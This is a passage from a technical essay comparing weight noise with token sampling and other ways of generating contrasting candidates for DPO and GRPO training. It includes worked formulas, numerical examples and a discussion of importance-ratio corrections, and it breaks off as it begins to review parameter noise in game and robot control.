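# Weight Perturbation versus Output Sampling for Generating Contrasting Training Candidates

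## How candidate outputs become a training signal

A large language model is a program that continues text. After it has learned from a very large body of writing, its developers usually train it further by comparing its outputs. The model produces several outputs, called *candidates*, for the same prompt. A person or a program judges which are better, and a training algorithm makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Any judgement that ranks candidates is a *preference signal*. It may be a person's choice between two replies, a score from a reward model (a second network that predicts such choices), or an automatic check of the final answer to a maths problem.

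Training by comparison requires candidates that differ. Most developers get them by running one model several times with random sampling. They could also add random noise to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), switch off some of its units at random, use several models, or reword the prompt. The choice can matter because these methods can produce different mistakes, and training by comparison can correct a mistake only when it appears alongside a better candidate. For some purposes, though, the methods may be interchangeable.

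### From logits to text

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step the network processes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, which is 1 by default. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as $\pi(y|x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t|y_{<t}, x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $\pi$ is the model.

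Take an invented model that has to continue "The capital of Australia is", and suppose only three tokens are in play:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2.0 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Canberra | 1.0 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0.0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so this model answers Sydney, which is wrong, every time. It also can't produce different candidates to compare, because the same model and context always give the same string (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Sampling instead draws each token according to its probability, and at temperature 1 the model gives the right answer about one time in four.

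Dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order, so no temperature makes Canberra more likely than Sydney. A higher temperature only moves the three probabilities closer to a third each. It also raises the probabilities of the least likely options by the largest factor. Between T = 1 and T = 2, Canberra's probability rises by a quarter while Melbourne's doubles, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of similarly unlikely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin describe this problem even at temperature 1: each odd token is improbable, but together they have enough probability to produce weird sentences. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to such tokens, an output of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all. A common remedy is nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, such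 as 0.95.

Raising the temperature makes outputs more varied but lowers their quality, a trade-off that Holtzman and colleagues (2019) already treated as established in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The best balance depends on what the candidates are for. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 when $k$ was 1 and 0.8 when $k$ was 100.

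To estimate pass@k they generate $n$ answers, at least as many as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten sampled answers are right, pass@5, the chance that five of them drawn at random include a right one, is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler estimate, $1-(1-0.2)^5$, gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The measure matters for training because it roughly indicates whether sampling can produce a right answer at all. Their main model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

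### Training on pairs

A *preference pair* consists of two candidates for one prompt, of which the judge chose one and rejected the other. The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to them. It then trains the language model to score highly on that reward without moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They showed that the best possible result of the older procedure ties the reward $r$ to the model's own probabilities:

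$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is the gain of answer $y$: its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under a reference model. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new model near it. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, but it depends only on the prompt. Two candidates for the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The difference is all that's needed, because the method assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one candidate is $\sigma$(difference in reward), where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. The loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ follows:

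$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. At the start, the trained model equals the reference, so both gains are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. After some training steps, the log-probabilities are −38 and −41. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the bracketed term is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.474. If the difference had moved by 5 in the wrong direction, the loss would have risen to 0.974.

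The loss includes only two answers, so if the model has a worse habit that appears in neither, training affects it only as a side effect. If the two answers are identical, the bracket is zero for any weights, so the loss stays at 0.693 and the pair provides no training signal.

Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both candidates from the reference model and having people label them, though they expected practitioners to prefer existing public datasets. Either way, the pairs are fixed before training begins. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this offline training and reports that offline DPO tends to do worse than online methods, which generate fresh candidates as the model changes. One plausible reason is that a fixed dataset contains the mistakes of the model that produced it, and the model in training may no longer make them.

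### Training on groups

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares more than two candidates at once. It comes from Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, who were training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics. The standard algorithm of the time, PPO, needed an extra network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. For each question the model produces $G$ candidates (64 in their case), each gets a reward $r_i$, and the *advantage* of candidate $i$ is

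$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

When the reward depends only on the finished output, every token in a candidate receives that candidate's advantage. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with limits on the size of each update.

Suppose the invented model answers the Australia question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With two right answers out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1. A single right answer among 64 candidates gets +7.94, so a rare correct answer has a large effect on training.

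If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, each reward equals the mean, each advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO therefore learns only from *mixed groups*, which contain both a success and a failure. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) treats "zero-advantage groups" as a main cause of stalled training. How often these groups occur depends on how the candidates are generated.

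Shao and colleagues found some direct evidence that it matters which model generates the candidates. They compared two versions of a simpler method that trains only on correct answers, one using answers from the starting model and the other using answers from the current model. The two did about equally well early in training, when both models still produced similar text, but the version using the current model did clearly better later.

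### Five ways to make candidates differ

With **output sampling**, the model stays fixed and each token is sampled at random. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that this is equivalent to adding a new random perturbation to the logits at every step and picking the token with the highest result. Each perturbation applies to only one token, but later tokens depend on that token, so one unusual choice can change the whole solution. However, nothing pushes the next unusual choice in the same direction. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* that such unconnected deviations accumulate over a long chain of reasoning and make it less coherent.

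Weight noise changes the model before it writes anything. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) defines each perturbed model by a random seed, which generates one random number per weight, and a noise scale, which sets how large the changes are. Bai and colleagues draw the noise once at the start of each training iteration and keep it fixed while the model generates complete outputs. Plappert and colleagues (2017) studied the idea earlier, on control tasks, in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*. They observed that when the same state recurs, parameter noise gives a consistent action, while action noise almost always gives a different one.

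Perturbing a network's weights changes its logits and, unlike changing the temperature, can reorder them, a difference that Venkatkrishna and colleagues stress. If the noise moved the three logits in the example from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, Canberra would have a probability of 0.53 and even greedy decoding would produce it. Another draw of noise could just as easily rank Melbourne first.

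Reordering is possible without changing the weights. Dufour and colleagues add a random vector, a *logit bias*, to the model's logits and keep it fixed across the whole output and all prompts. This shifts a token's logit by the same amount in every context, whereas the shift from weight noise varies with context.

**Dropout** is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network on each pass. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on so that each pass uses a different part of the network. Standard implementations choose new units to switch off on every pass, which for a language model means at every token. Making the perturbation persist for a whole output requires extra code to keep the same units off.

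**Several models** can supply one candidate each. They may be models trained differently or saved perturbed copies of one model, and their differences last as long as the models do. **Changing the input** alters the prompt but not the model. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tried paraphrasing the question and adding deliberate typing errors, among other changes. The altered prompt stays in the context, so it influences the whole output.

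| Source of difference | Where the randomness enters | How long one draw lasts | Can it change which token ranks first? | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output sampling | The choice of each token | One token | No: temperature changes the probabilities but keeps their order | Lowest: one model serves every candidate |
| Weight noise | The model's parameters | At least a whole output, often a whole batch | Yes | Similar computation, plus time to load each perturbed model |
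| Dropout left on | Units inside the network | One token by default, a whole output if the program keeps the same units off | Yes | Close to output sampling |
| Several models | Separate training, or separate perturbations | As long as the models exist | Yes | Highest: someone must obtain, store and run each model |
| Changed input | The wording or spelling of the prompt | A whole output | Yes | One extra call to write paraphrases, almost nothing for typing errors |

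The efficiency of candidate generation matters because it takes 70–80% of training time, by the figure that Bai and colleagues cite. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues used several perturbed models per training step, computation stayed about the same as in ordinary GRPO, but clock time rose to roughly 1.5 times as much because the hardware had to process small batches between weight changes. Running several distinct models is even more demanding, and Kozodoi and colleagues say it is often impractical at deployment scale.

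Researchers also combine these methods, which makes their experiments harder to interpret than the table suggests. Kozodoi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75 with every change they made to the input. Bai and colleagues use one perturbed model for a whole iteration, so all the candidates in a group share the same weight noise and differ only because of output sampling. One method from Venkatkrishna and colleagues splits each group of 16 candidates among four perturbed models, so weight noise also contributes to the differences between the candidates being compared.

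### The generator as a limit

A preference signal ranks the candidates it is given and nothing else. Suppose the model put 99.9% of its probability on Sydney. About 94% of groups of 64 candidates would then contain no other answer, and a perfect judge could do nothing with them. Drawing more samples is a poor cure for a mistake this stable. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, starts from the observation that one model with one prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. If the errors of $N$ attempts have an average correlation $\rho$, the attempts are worth only

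$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight attempts count as 2.6, and 64 would count as only 3.2. The formula is about majority voting, so it carries over to training only loosely, but the difficulty is the same.

Shao and colleagues seem to have encountered this problem. Their reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over the model's answers but did not change pass@k. The model gave correct answers more reliably on problems it could already solve, but it did not solve new ones. They suspected that plain nucleus sampling was part of the reason.

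More variety among candidates does not always help. The study of competition mathematics assigned different reasoning strategies to different attempts to make their errors less alike, but this did not work. Kozodoi and colleagues found that typing errors in the prompt made candidates disagree on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases and 22.8% for plain resampling, yet paraphrases improved accuracy more than typing errors did. Training needs a generator that pairs the model's own persistent mistakes with better outputs, often enough to learn from and within a practical compute budget. Researchers still disagree about whether weight noise does this better than output sampling.

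## Theory: which errors each mechanism can put into a comparison

The training formulas show, without any experiments, which errors a comparison can correct and what kinds of candidates each source of randomness can produce. They can't show how often a random change to the weights does anything useful, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

### What one pair can correct

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. The direction of each step comes from the *gradient* of the loss, its derivative with respect to every weight. Write $m$ for the bracketed term in the DPO loss, so that $m = \beta g(y_w) - \beta g(y_l)$ and $L = -\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities drop out when one differentiates $m$, and the chain rule gives

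$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

Each step goes against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, on both. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.050. It falls to 0.038 once the difference between the two log-probabilities has shifted by 5 in favor of the chosen answer, and would rise to 0.062 if the difference had shifted by 5 in favor of the rejected one.

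The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the bracket is really a difference between two sums, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it:

$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y^w_t|x, y^w_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y^l_t|x, y^l_{<t})$$

If both answers open with the same 30 tokens, each of those tokens has the same context in both answers, so the two terms at each position are equal and cancel. For example, if two solutions to a word problem begin by misreading the question in the same words, and one still reaches the right total, the pair gives no direct signal about the misreading. Training on the later tokens still changes weights that the opening also depends on, but this side effect could make the misreading more or less likely.

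The cancellation stops after the first difference, even where the two texts use the same words, because those words now follow different text. Consistent with this, *TAB-PO* (2026), which trains models to produce structured data, found that a visible share of the gradient in DPO and several of its variants came from brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names, none of which determined whether an answer was right. Near-identical pairs can also do harm because training on them can make both answers less likely, as *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows.

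It also matters which error the pair leaves out. Take the invented model again, with logits of 2 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne, and pretend that training can change these three logits directly. The derivative of a token's log-probability is $1 - p$ with respect to its own logit and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other logit. Subtract the rejected token's derivatives from the chosen token's, and the probabilities all cancel. What remains is +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for everything else. Here is the effect of a step that moves the two logits by half a point each:

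| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| After a pair that prefers Canberra to Sydney | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| After a pair that prefers Canberra to Melbourne | 0.592 | 0.359 | 0.049 |

Both pairs help, but the second closes the gap between the right answer and Sydney, the model's actual mistake, half as fast as the first. It raises the right answer's logit but leaves Sydney's at 2.

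Now suppose the rejected answer is a fourth city, which the trained model gives a probability of only 0.001 because only a perturbed copy of the model would name it. The same step takes Canberra to 0.348. Almost all of that increase comes from raising Canberra's logit, since lowering the fourth city's logit frees almost no probability. This pair can still be useful for its chosen answer, but its rejected answer corrects an error that the trained model rarely makes.

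The DPO loss doesn't account for this. It depends on logarithms, so cutting a probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the loss as much as cutting one from 0.5 to 0.05. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum whatever happens to the chosen answer. The weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$ shrinks slowly as the pair separates. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches a tenth of its starting value only when the two gains differ by about 29, by which point the ratio between the two probabilities has changed by a factor of several trillion.

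*InfoPO* (2025) describes the gradient as becoming extremely large when the rejected answer's probability nears zero. That is true of the derivative with respect to the probability itself, which contains the factor $1/\pi$. The derivative with respect to a token's logit is $1-p$, which can't exceed 1. So at the level of logits, the push against an error that the model never makes doesn't explode, but it stays at full strength even though there is nothing left to fix.

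### What a group can correct

Much the same holds for GRPO. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every candidate shares an opening, the pushes on that opening cancel. At the first update, they cancel exactly if the loss weights all tokens equally, but only approximately if it first divides each candidate's contribution by its length, as Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) do in *PATS*. If only some candidates share an opening, it receives the sum of their advantages. In the earlier group with one success and three failures, the advantages were +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If the three failures share a misreading that the success avoids, the misreading gets a total push of −1.73.

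For an error that can occur anywhere in the text, one can work out the average push. Let a fraction $q$ of candidates contain the error, and let it lower the average reward by $d$. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the mean, the average push on the error in a large group is the covariance between making the error and earning the reward:

$$-\,q(1-q)\,d$$

This is zero when all or none of the candidates make the error, and largest when half of them do. An error in 99% of candidates gets about a twenty-fifth of the push that an equally harmful error gets at 50%, so the model's most consistent mistakes are among the hardest to correct.

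Here $q$ is the rate at which the candidate generator makes the error. If a perturbed model makes an error half the time, the group of candidates gives the strongest possible signal about that error, even if the trained model never makes it. Weight noise helps when it moves $q$ away from 1 for an error that the trained model does make.

With a right-or-wrong reward, a group also has to be mixed before it produces any signal. If $n$ candidates succeed independently, each with probability $p$, then all of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

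$$M(p) = 1-(1-p)^n-p^n$$

*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) also gives the slope, $n[(1-p)^{n-1}-p^{n-1}]$, which is positive below $p = 0.5$ and negative above it. The second derivative, $-n(n-1)[(1-p)^{n-2}+p^{n-2}]$, is negative everywhere, so the curve is concave and peaks at $p = 0.5$.

The chance that a group of 16 candidates gives a signal is 0.149 at a success rate of $p = 0.01$, 0.815 at $p = 0.1$ and almost 1 at $p = 0.5$. Most groups give no signal when $p$ is below about 4.2%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives a similar threshold and reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for prompts where every candidate fails. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems within 16 attempts.

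These formulas assume independent candidates, and a shared perturbation breaks that assumption. Suppose that on some hard prompt, one perturbation in ten gives a success rate of 0.1 and the other nine give zero, so the average is 0.01. A trainer who wants 16 candidates could draw a new perturbation for each, draw four perturbations and take four candidates from each, or use one perturbation for all 16.

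With fresh perturbations, each candidate succeeds independently with probability 0.01, so the group is mixed with probability $1-0.99^{16} = 0.149$. With four perturbations, all four candidates from a given perturbation fail with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^4 = 0.966$, and the whole group fails with probability $0.966^4 = 0.869$. With one shared perturbation, no candidate can succeed in nine groups out of ten on average, and each remaining group is mixed with probability 0.815.

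| Perturbations in a group of 16 | Chance of a mixed group | Successes in an average mixed group | Average variance of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, one per candidate | 0.149 | 1.1 | 0.0093 |
| 4, with four candidates each | 0.131 | 1.2 | 0.0091 |
| 1, shared by all | 0.081 | 2.0 | 0.0084 |

Sharing lowers the chance of a mixed group because $M$ is concave, which means that its average value over several success rates is at most its value at the average rate. So for a given average success rate, varying the rate between groups can only reduce the number of mixed groups.

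The other two columns show that losing mixed groups is a little less serious than it looks. Every arrangement produces 0.16 successes per group on average, so when fewer groups are mixed, each mixed group contains more successes. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that when a group has only one success, everything the update learns from success comes from a single output, and that the signal-to-noise ratio improves as successes accumulate. If the trainer doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, as in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, the variance of the rewards is the better measure. By that measure, sharing one perturbation reduces the signal by about 9%, though it removes 45% of the mixed groups.

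Sharing a perturbation among candidates does much more harm if each perturbation makes the model either always right or always wrong on the prompt. Suppose one perturbation in ten makes it always right. A group of 16 candidates then contains both right and wrong answers 81% of the time if each candidate has its own perturbation, and 34% of the time if the group shares four. With a single shared perturbation, the group is never mixed, because noise that corrects the error corrects it in every candidate and leaves no wrong answer for comparison. For a persistent mistake, the useful comparison is therefore between differently perturbed models. The method from Venkatkrishna and colleagues allows this comparison by dividing 16 candidates among four perturbed models, while the method from Bai and colleagues doesn't because it uses only one.

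Persistence within a group is therefore no advantage in itself. The average success rate on hard prompts has to rise, and it has to rise substantially if the whole group shares one perturbation. In the first example, about 18% of perturbations would have to be good, instead of 10%, for one shared perturbation to match 16 independent draws at the old rate.

There is some reason to expect weight noise to raise the average success rate on hard prompts. Suppose the noise shifts the log-odds of success, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time then has an average success rate of about 1.6%, because the rate can rise much further than it can fall. By symmetry, a prompt with a success rate of 99% drops to about 98.4%. But a mean of 0 is optimistic, because random changes to a trained network usually damage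 it. If the noise also lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on average, the gain on the hard prompt disappears. Only experiments can determine whether the damage outweighs the effect of the spread.

More varied candidates also do not guarantee more varied rewards. Shi and colleagues replayed household tasks in a text-based simulator with frozen checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, making eight attempts per task with and without a library of written hints. For the checkpoint from training step 30, the hints raised the entropy of the model's actions from 4.85 to 4.95 and widened the range of situations it reached. The standard deviation of the rewards barely changed, at 0.316 without hints and 0.313 with them.

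### Reordering tokens and linking steps

Temperature can't reorder tokens at any single step, but plain temperature sampling can still produce any possible answer. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so at any positive temperature every token has some chance at every step. The limit of plain temperature sampling is that it produces some answers only rarely, whereas nucleus sampling rules some tokens out entirely.

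Temperature can change the ranking of complete answers even though it preserves the ranking of options at each step. Suppose a model starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A it has two ways to continue, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and after B it has only one. At temperature 1, the most likely complete answer is the one that starts with B, at 0.40, against 0.33 for the more likely of the two that start with A. At temperature 0.5, that A answer becomes the most likely, at 0.41 against 0.31 for the B answer.

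To see what weight noise does, write the model's weights as one long list $\theta$ and add $\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ contains one standard normal random number per weight and $\sigma$ is the noise scale. For small noise, each logit changes roughly in a straight line:

$$\ell(\theta+\sigma\epsilon) \approx \ell(\theta) + \sigma J\epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the list of logits and $J$ is the table of their derivatives, with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each weight. The next terms in the expansion grow with $\sigma^2$, so the approximation fails for large noise. At the scale Dufour and colleagues used, however, it predicts about 90% of the changes in the top-ranked token.

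Suppose a rival token trails the favoured token by $\Delta$ logits, and let $d$ be the difference between their two rows of $J$. Weight noise changes the gap by $\sigma\, d\cdot\epsilon$, a normal random variable with standard deviation $\sigma\|d\|$. The rival overtakes the favoured token when this change exceeds $\Delta$, which happens with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/(\sigma\|d\|))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Weight noise therefore reorders tokens mainly when their logits are close.

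Normal noise on the logits also selects very unlikely tokens less often than temperature sampling does, a difference that gets less attention than reordering. Dufour and colleagues compare the two methods for a pair of competing tokens. When the tokens' logits are close, the methods behave alike, with a noise scale of $\sigma$ matching a temperature of about $0.83\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a gap of 1 logit, the weaker token wins 24% of the time under the noise and 23% under sampling. With a gap of 5, it wins 0.02% of the time under the noise and 0.24% under sampling, about twelve times as often. A trainer could get some of the same benefit with less effort by using nucleus sampling to exclude the least likely tokens.

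The other difference is that weight noise persists across steps. It uses one $\epsilon$ for the whole output, so the changes at different steps are correlated. By the formula above, the correlation between the changes at steps $t$ and $s$ is the cosine of the angle between $d_t$ and $d_s$. If the two vectors point the same way, noise that promotes the rival token at one step also tends to promote it at the other.

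Suppose, as an illustration, that a correct solution requires the model to depart from its favoured token at five places, each with probability 0.1. Independent draws make all five departures once in 100,000 attempts. Under a persistent shift, the result depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the five changes | Chance of all five departures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 170 |
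| 1 | 1 in 10 |

Persistence across tokens is the best theoretical argument for weight noise, but its benefit may be limited. It helps only if the same change to the weights makes several of the required departures more likely. If noise that helps with one departure hinders another, the chance of producing them all can be lower than with independent draws. The same perturbation also affects the several hundred tokens that needed no change.

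The example also understates how often sampling produces all five departures, because one unusual token can change what follows. If the first departure is a sentence such as "Try a proof by contradiction instead", the next four may become likely. With probabilities of 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for each of the rest, sampling makes all five about once in 77 attempts. The calculation that treats the departures as independent applies only when they are unrelated in the text, and unrelated departures would share a direction in the weights only by a further coincidence.

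The simplest case is a single weight matrix that acts on the network's internal activations, $a_t$ at step $t$, and adds the result to the model's running state. Noise $N$ in that matrix adds $N a_t$ to the state. If the entries of $N$ are independent, the additions at steps $t$ and $s$ have a correlation equal to the cosine between $a_t$ and $a_s$. The later layers that turn the state into logits complicate this, but it suggests that weight noise pushes the same way in contexts that the network represents similarly, and in unrelated directions elsewhere. Weight noise might therefore add or remove a whole habit, such as dropping minus signs whenever the model expands brackets.

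A fixed logit bias is cruder because it ignores context. Dufour and colleagues show that it matches fresh noise exactly if no token competes twice, since each decision then depends on a part of the bias that no earlier decision used. When the same tokens compete again, persistence can help or hurt. In their example, a model chooses between A and B twice, favouring A by 0.4 logits the first time and B by 0.4 logits the second, and the right answer is AB. Fresh noise produces AB 36% of the time. A persistent bias produces it only 20% of the time, because a bias strong enough to overcome one of the preferences gives AA or BB. If the model favours A by the same amount both times and the right answer is AA, persistence raises the chance of producing it from 36% to 60%.

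Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, try to prove a more general advantage. They treat a smaller model from the same family as if it were the large model with a fixed shift in its weights. This is only an analogy, because the two models have different numbers of weights. If each step leaves some reference path with probability at least $p$, the chance of still being on the path after $t$ steps is at most $(1-p)^t$, which is below 1% for $p = 0.01$ and $t = 500$. They conclude that token-level randomness weakens the link between early and late decisions, so different steps' contributions to the gradient partly cancel, whereas a persistent shift keeps them aligned.

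The first step is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The bound from Xu and colleagues caps the covariance between distant steps at a constant times the chance of having left the path. That chance grows with length, so the bound loosens where it would have to tighten to support the conclusion, and Xu and colleagues themselves call it vacuous in the limit. Their guarantee for persistent shifts subtracts a similar term, so it is positive only when the shift's aligned effect is large enough to outweigh that term. Persistent changes may well produce more coherent alternatives, but the proof doesn't establish that they do.

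### When one model writes and another learns

Weight noise usually brings a mismatch: the perturbed model generates the candidates, and the trainer then updates the clean one. (A raised temperature causes the same problem if the training code computes probabilities at temperature 1.) The policy-gradient step behind GRPO needs an average over the clean model's own outputs. Let $\pi$ be the clean model, $\tilde\pi$ the perturbed one, and $f(y)$ the contribution of output $y$ to the gradient, its advantage times $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Multiplying and dividing by $\tilde\pi(y)$ turns the average that the trainer wants into one that the available samples can estimate:

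$$\sum_y \pi(y) f(y) = \sum_y \tilde\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\tilde\pi(y)}\, f(y)$$

The fraction $w = \pi/\tilde\pi$ is the *importance ratio*. Each candidate from the perturbed model counts $w$ times. The identity requires $\tilde\pi$ to give some probability to everything that $\pi$ can produce, which softmax ensures. Take as the perturbed model the noisy copy from the previous section that ranked Canberra first:

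| Answer | Clean model | Perturbed model | Ratio | Ratio capped at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.665 | 0.354 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Canberra | 0.245 | 0.528 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The estimate is biased without the ratio, because the trainer would compute an update for a model that answers Canberra 53% of the time. Applying the ratio counts each Canberra answer as 0.46 of a candidate, which returns the weighted success rate to 0.245.

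With an exact correction, the extra Canberras don't change the average update, which is the same as ordinary sampling from the clean model would give. (In GRPO this is only approximate, because each advantage also depends on the other candidates in the group.) Weight noise can still make the signal steadier by replacing a rare success that counts fully with frequent ones that each count for little. Any average gain has to come from leaving the correction incomplete.

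In practice the correction is always incomplete, because exact ratios vary too much. The ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 145, and if each has a ratio of 0.99, it is about 0.007. A few candidates can then dominate the update, so the estimate may be useless on any one batch even though it is right on average. Bai and colleagues limit this variance by truncating the ratio, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, C)$. Lowering the cap $C$ reduces the variance but adds bias.

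A cap protects training from extreme updates by reducing the weight of the outputs most typical of the model being trained, whether they are right or wrong, which biases training against them. In the table, a cap of 1.5 affects only Sydney, the one answer that the clean model gives more often than the perturbed model does. The total weight falls from 1 to 0.87, and all of the lost weight comes from Sydney, the clean model's habitual mistake.

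The cap does nothing about ratios that are too small, and those matter more for new solutions. If the clean model makes each of the five departures with probability 0.1 and the perturbed model makes each with probability 0.9, each departure has a ratio of 1/9. The whole solution then has a ratio of 1/59,049, so an exact correction would give it almost no weight. Bai and colleagues apply the ratio to each token separately, so the five crucial tokens keep a ninth of their weight and the rest of the solution keeps nearly all of it. This method is biased even without a cap, because it ignores how rarely the clean model would have reached those positions. In this example, the bias lets the clean model learn from the solution.

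Venkatkrishna and colleagues are stricter in the method that mixes several perturbed models in a group. They compute the ratio for the whole output and discard any candidate whose ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 2. They use this correction because training stalled without it, but it would discard the five-departure solution, which is presumably the kind of discovery weight noise is meant to produce.

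Their simplest method avoids the mismatch. It draws one perturbation per update, generates every candidate with the perturbed weights, computes the gradient at those same weights, and applies it to the centre of the noise distribution. This is valid because the gradient of the perturbed models' average performance equals the average of their gradients. However, the method changes the goal from making one model good to making its perturbed versions good on average. All groups also share a single perturbation, which yields the fewest mixed groups in the example above.

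DPO has no importance ratio. Its weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, depends on how the two answers' probabilities have changed since training began, not on the probabilities the generator gave them. DPO therefore doesn't reduce the weight of a pair because its chosen answer is a correct solution that only a perturbed model would have found, or because its rejected answer contains an error that only a perturbed model would have made.

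## Weight noise against action noise in game and robot control

Researchers first compared weight noise with noise on the output in video games and robot control. In these tasks a program, the *agent*, receives a *state* (the pixels on a screen, or the angles of a robot's joints), takes an *action*, and gets a new state and sometimes a reward. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. One complete run is an *episode*. In text generation, an episode corresponds to one candidate output, a state to the text so far, and an action to a token. If the agent always took the action with the highest estimated value, its developers would never learn whether another action earned more reward, so they add noise to make it explore.

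### One draw per step or one per episode

Let $\pi_\theta(s_t)$ be the action that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives in state $s_t$. The two kinds of noise are

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t) + \epsilon_t \quad \text{(action noise)} \qquad\qquad a_t = \pi_{\theta+\epsilon}(s_t) \quad \text{(weight noise)}$$

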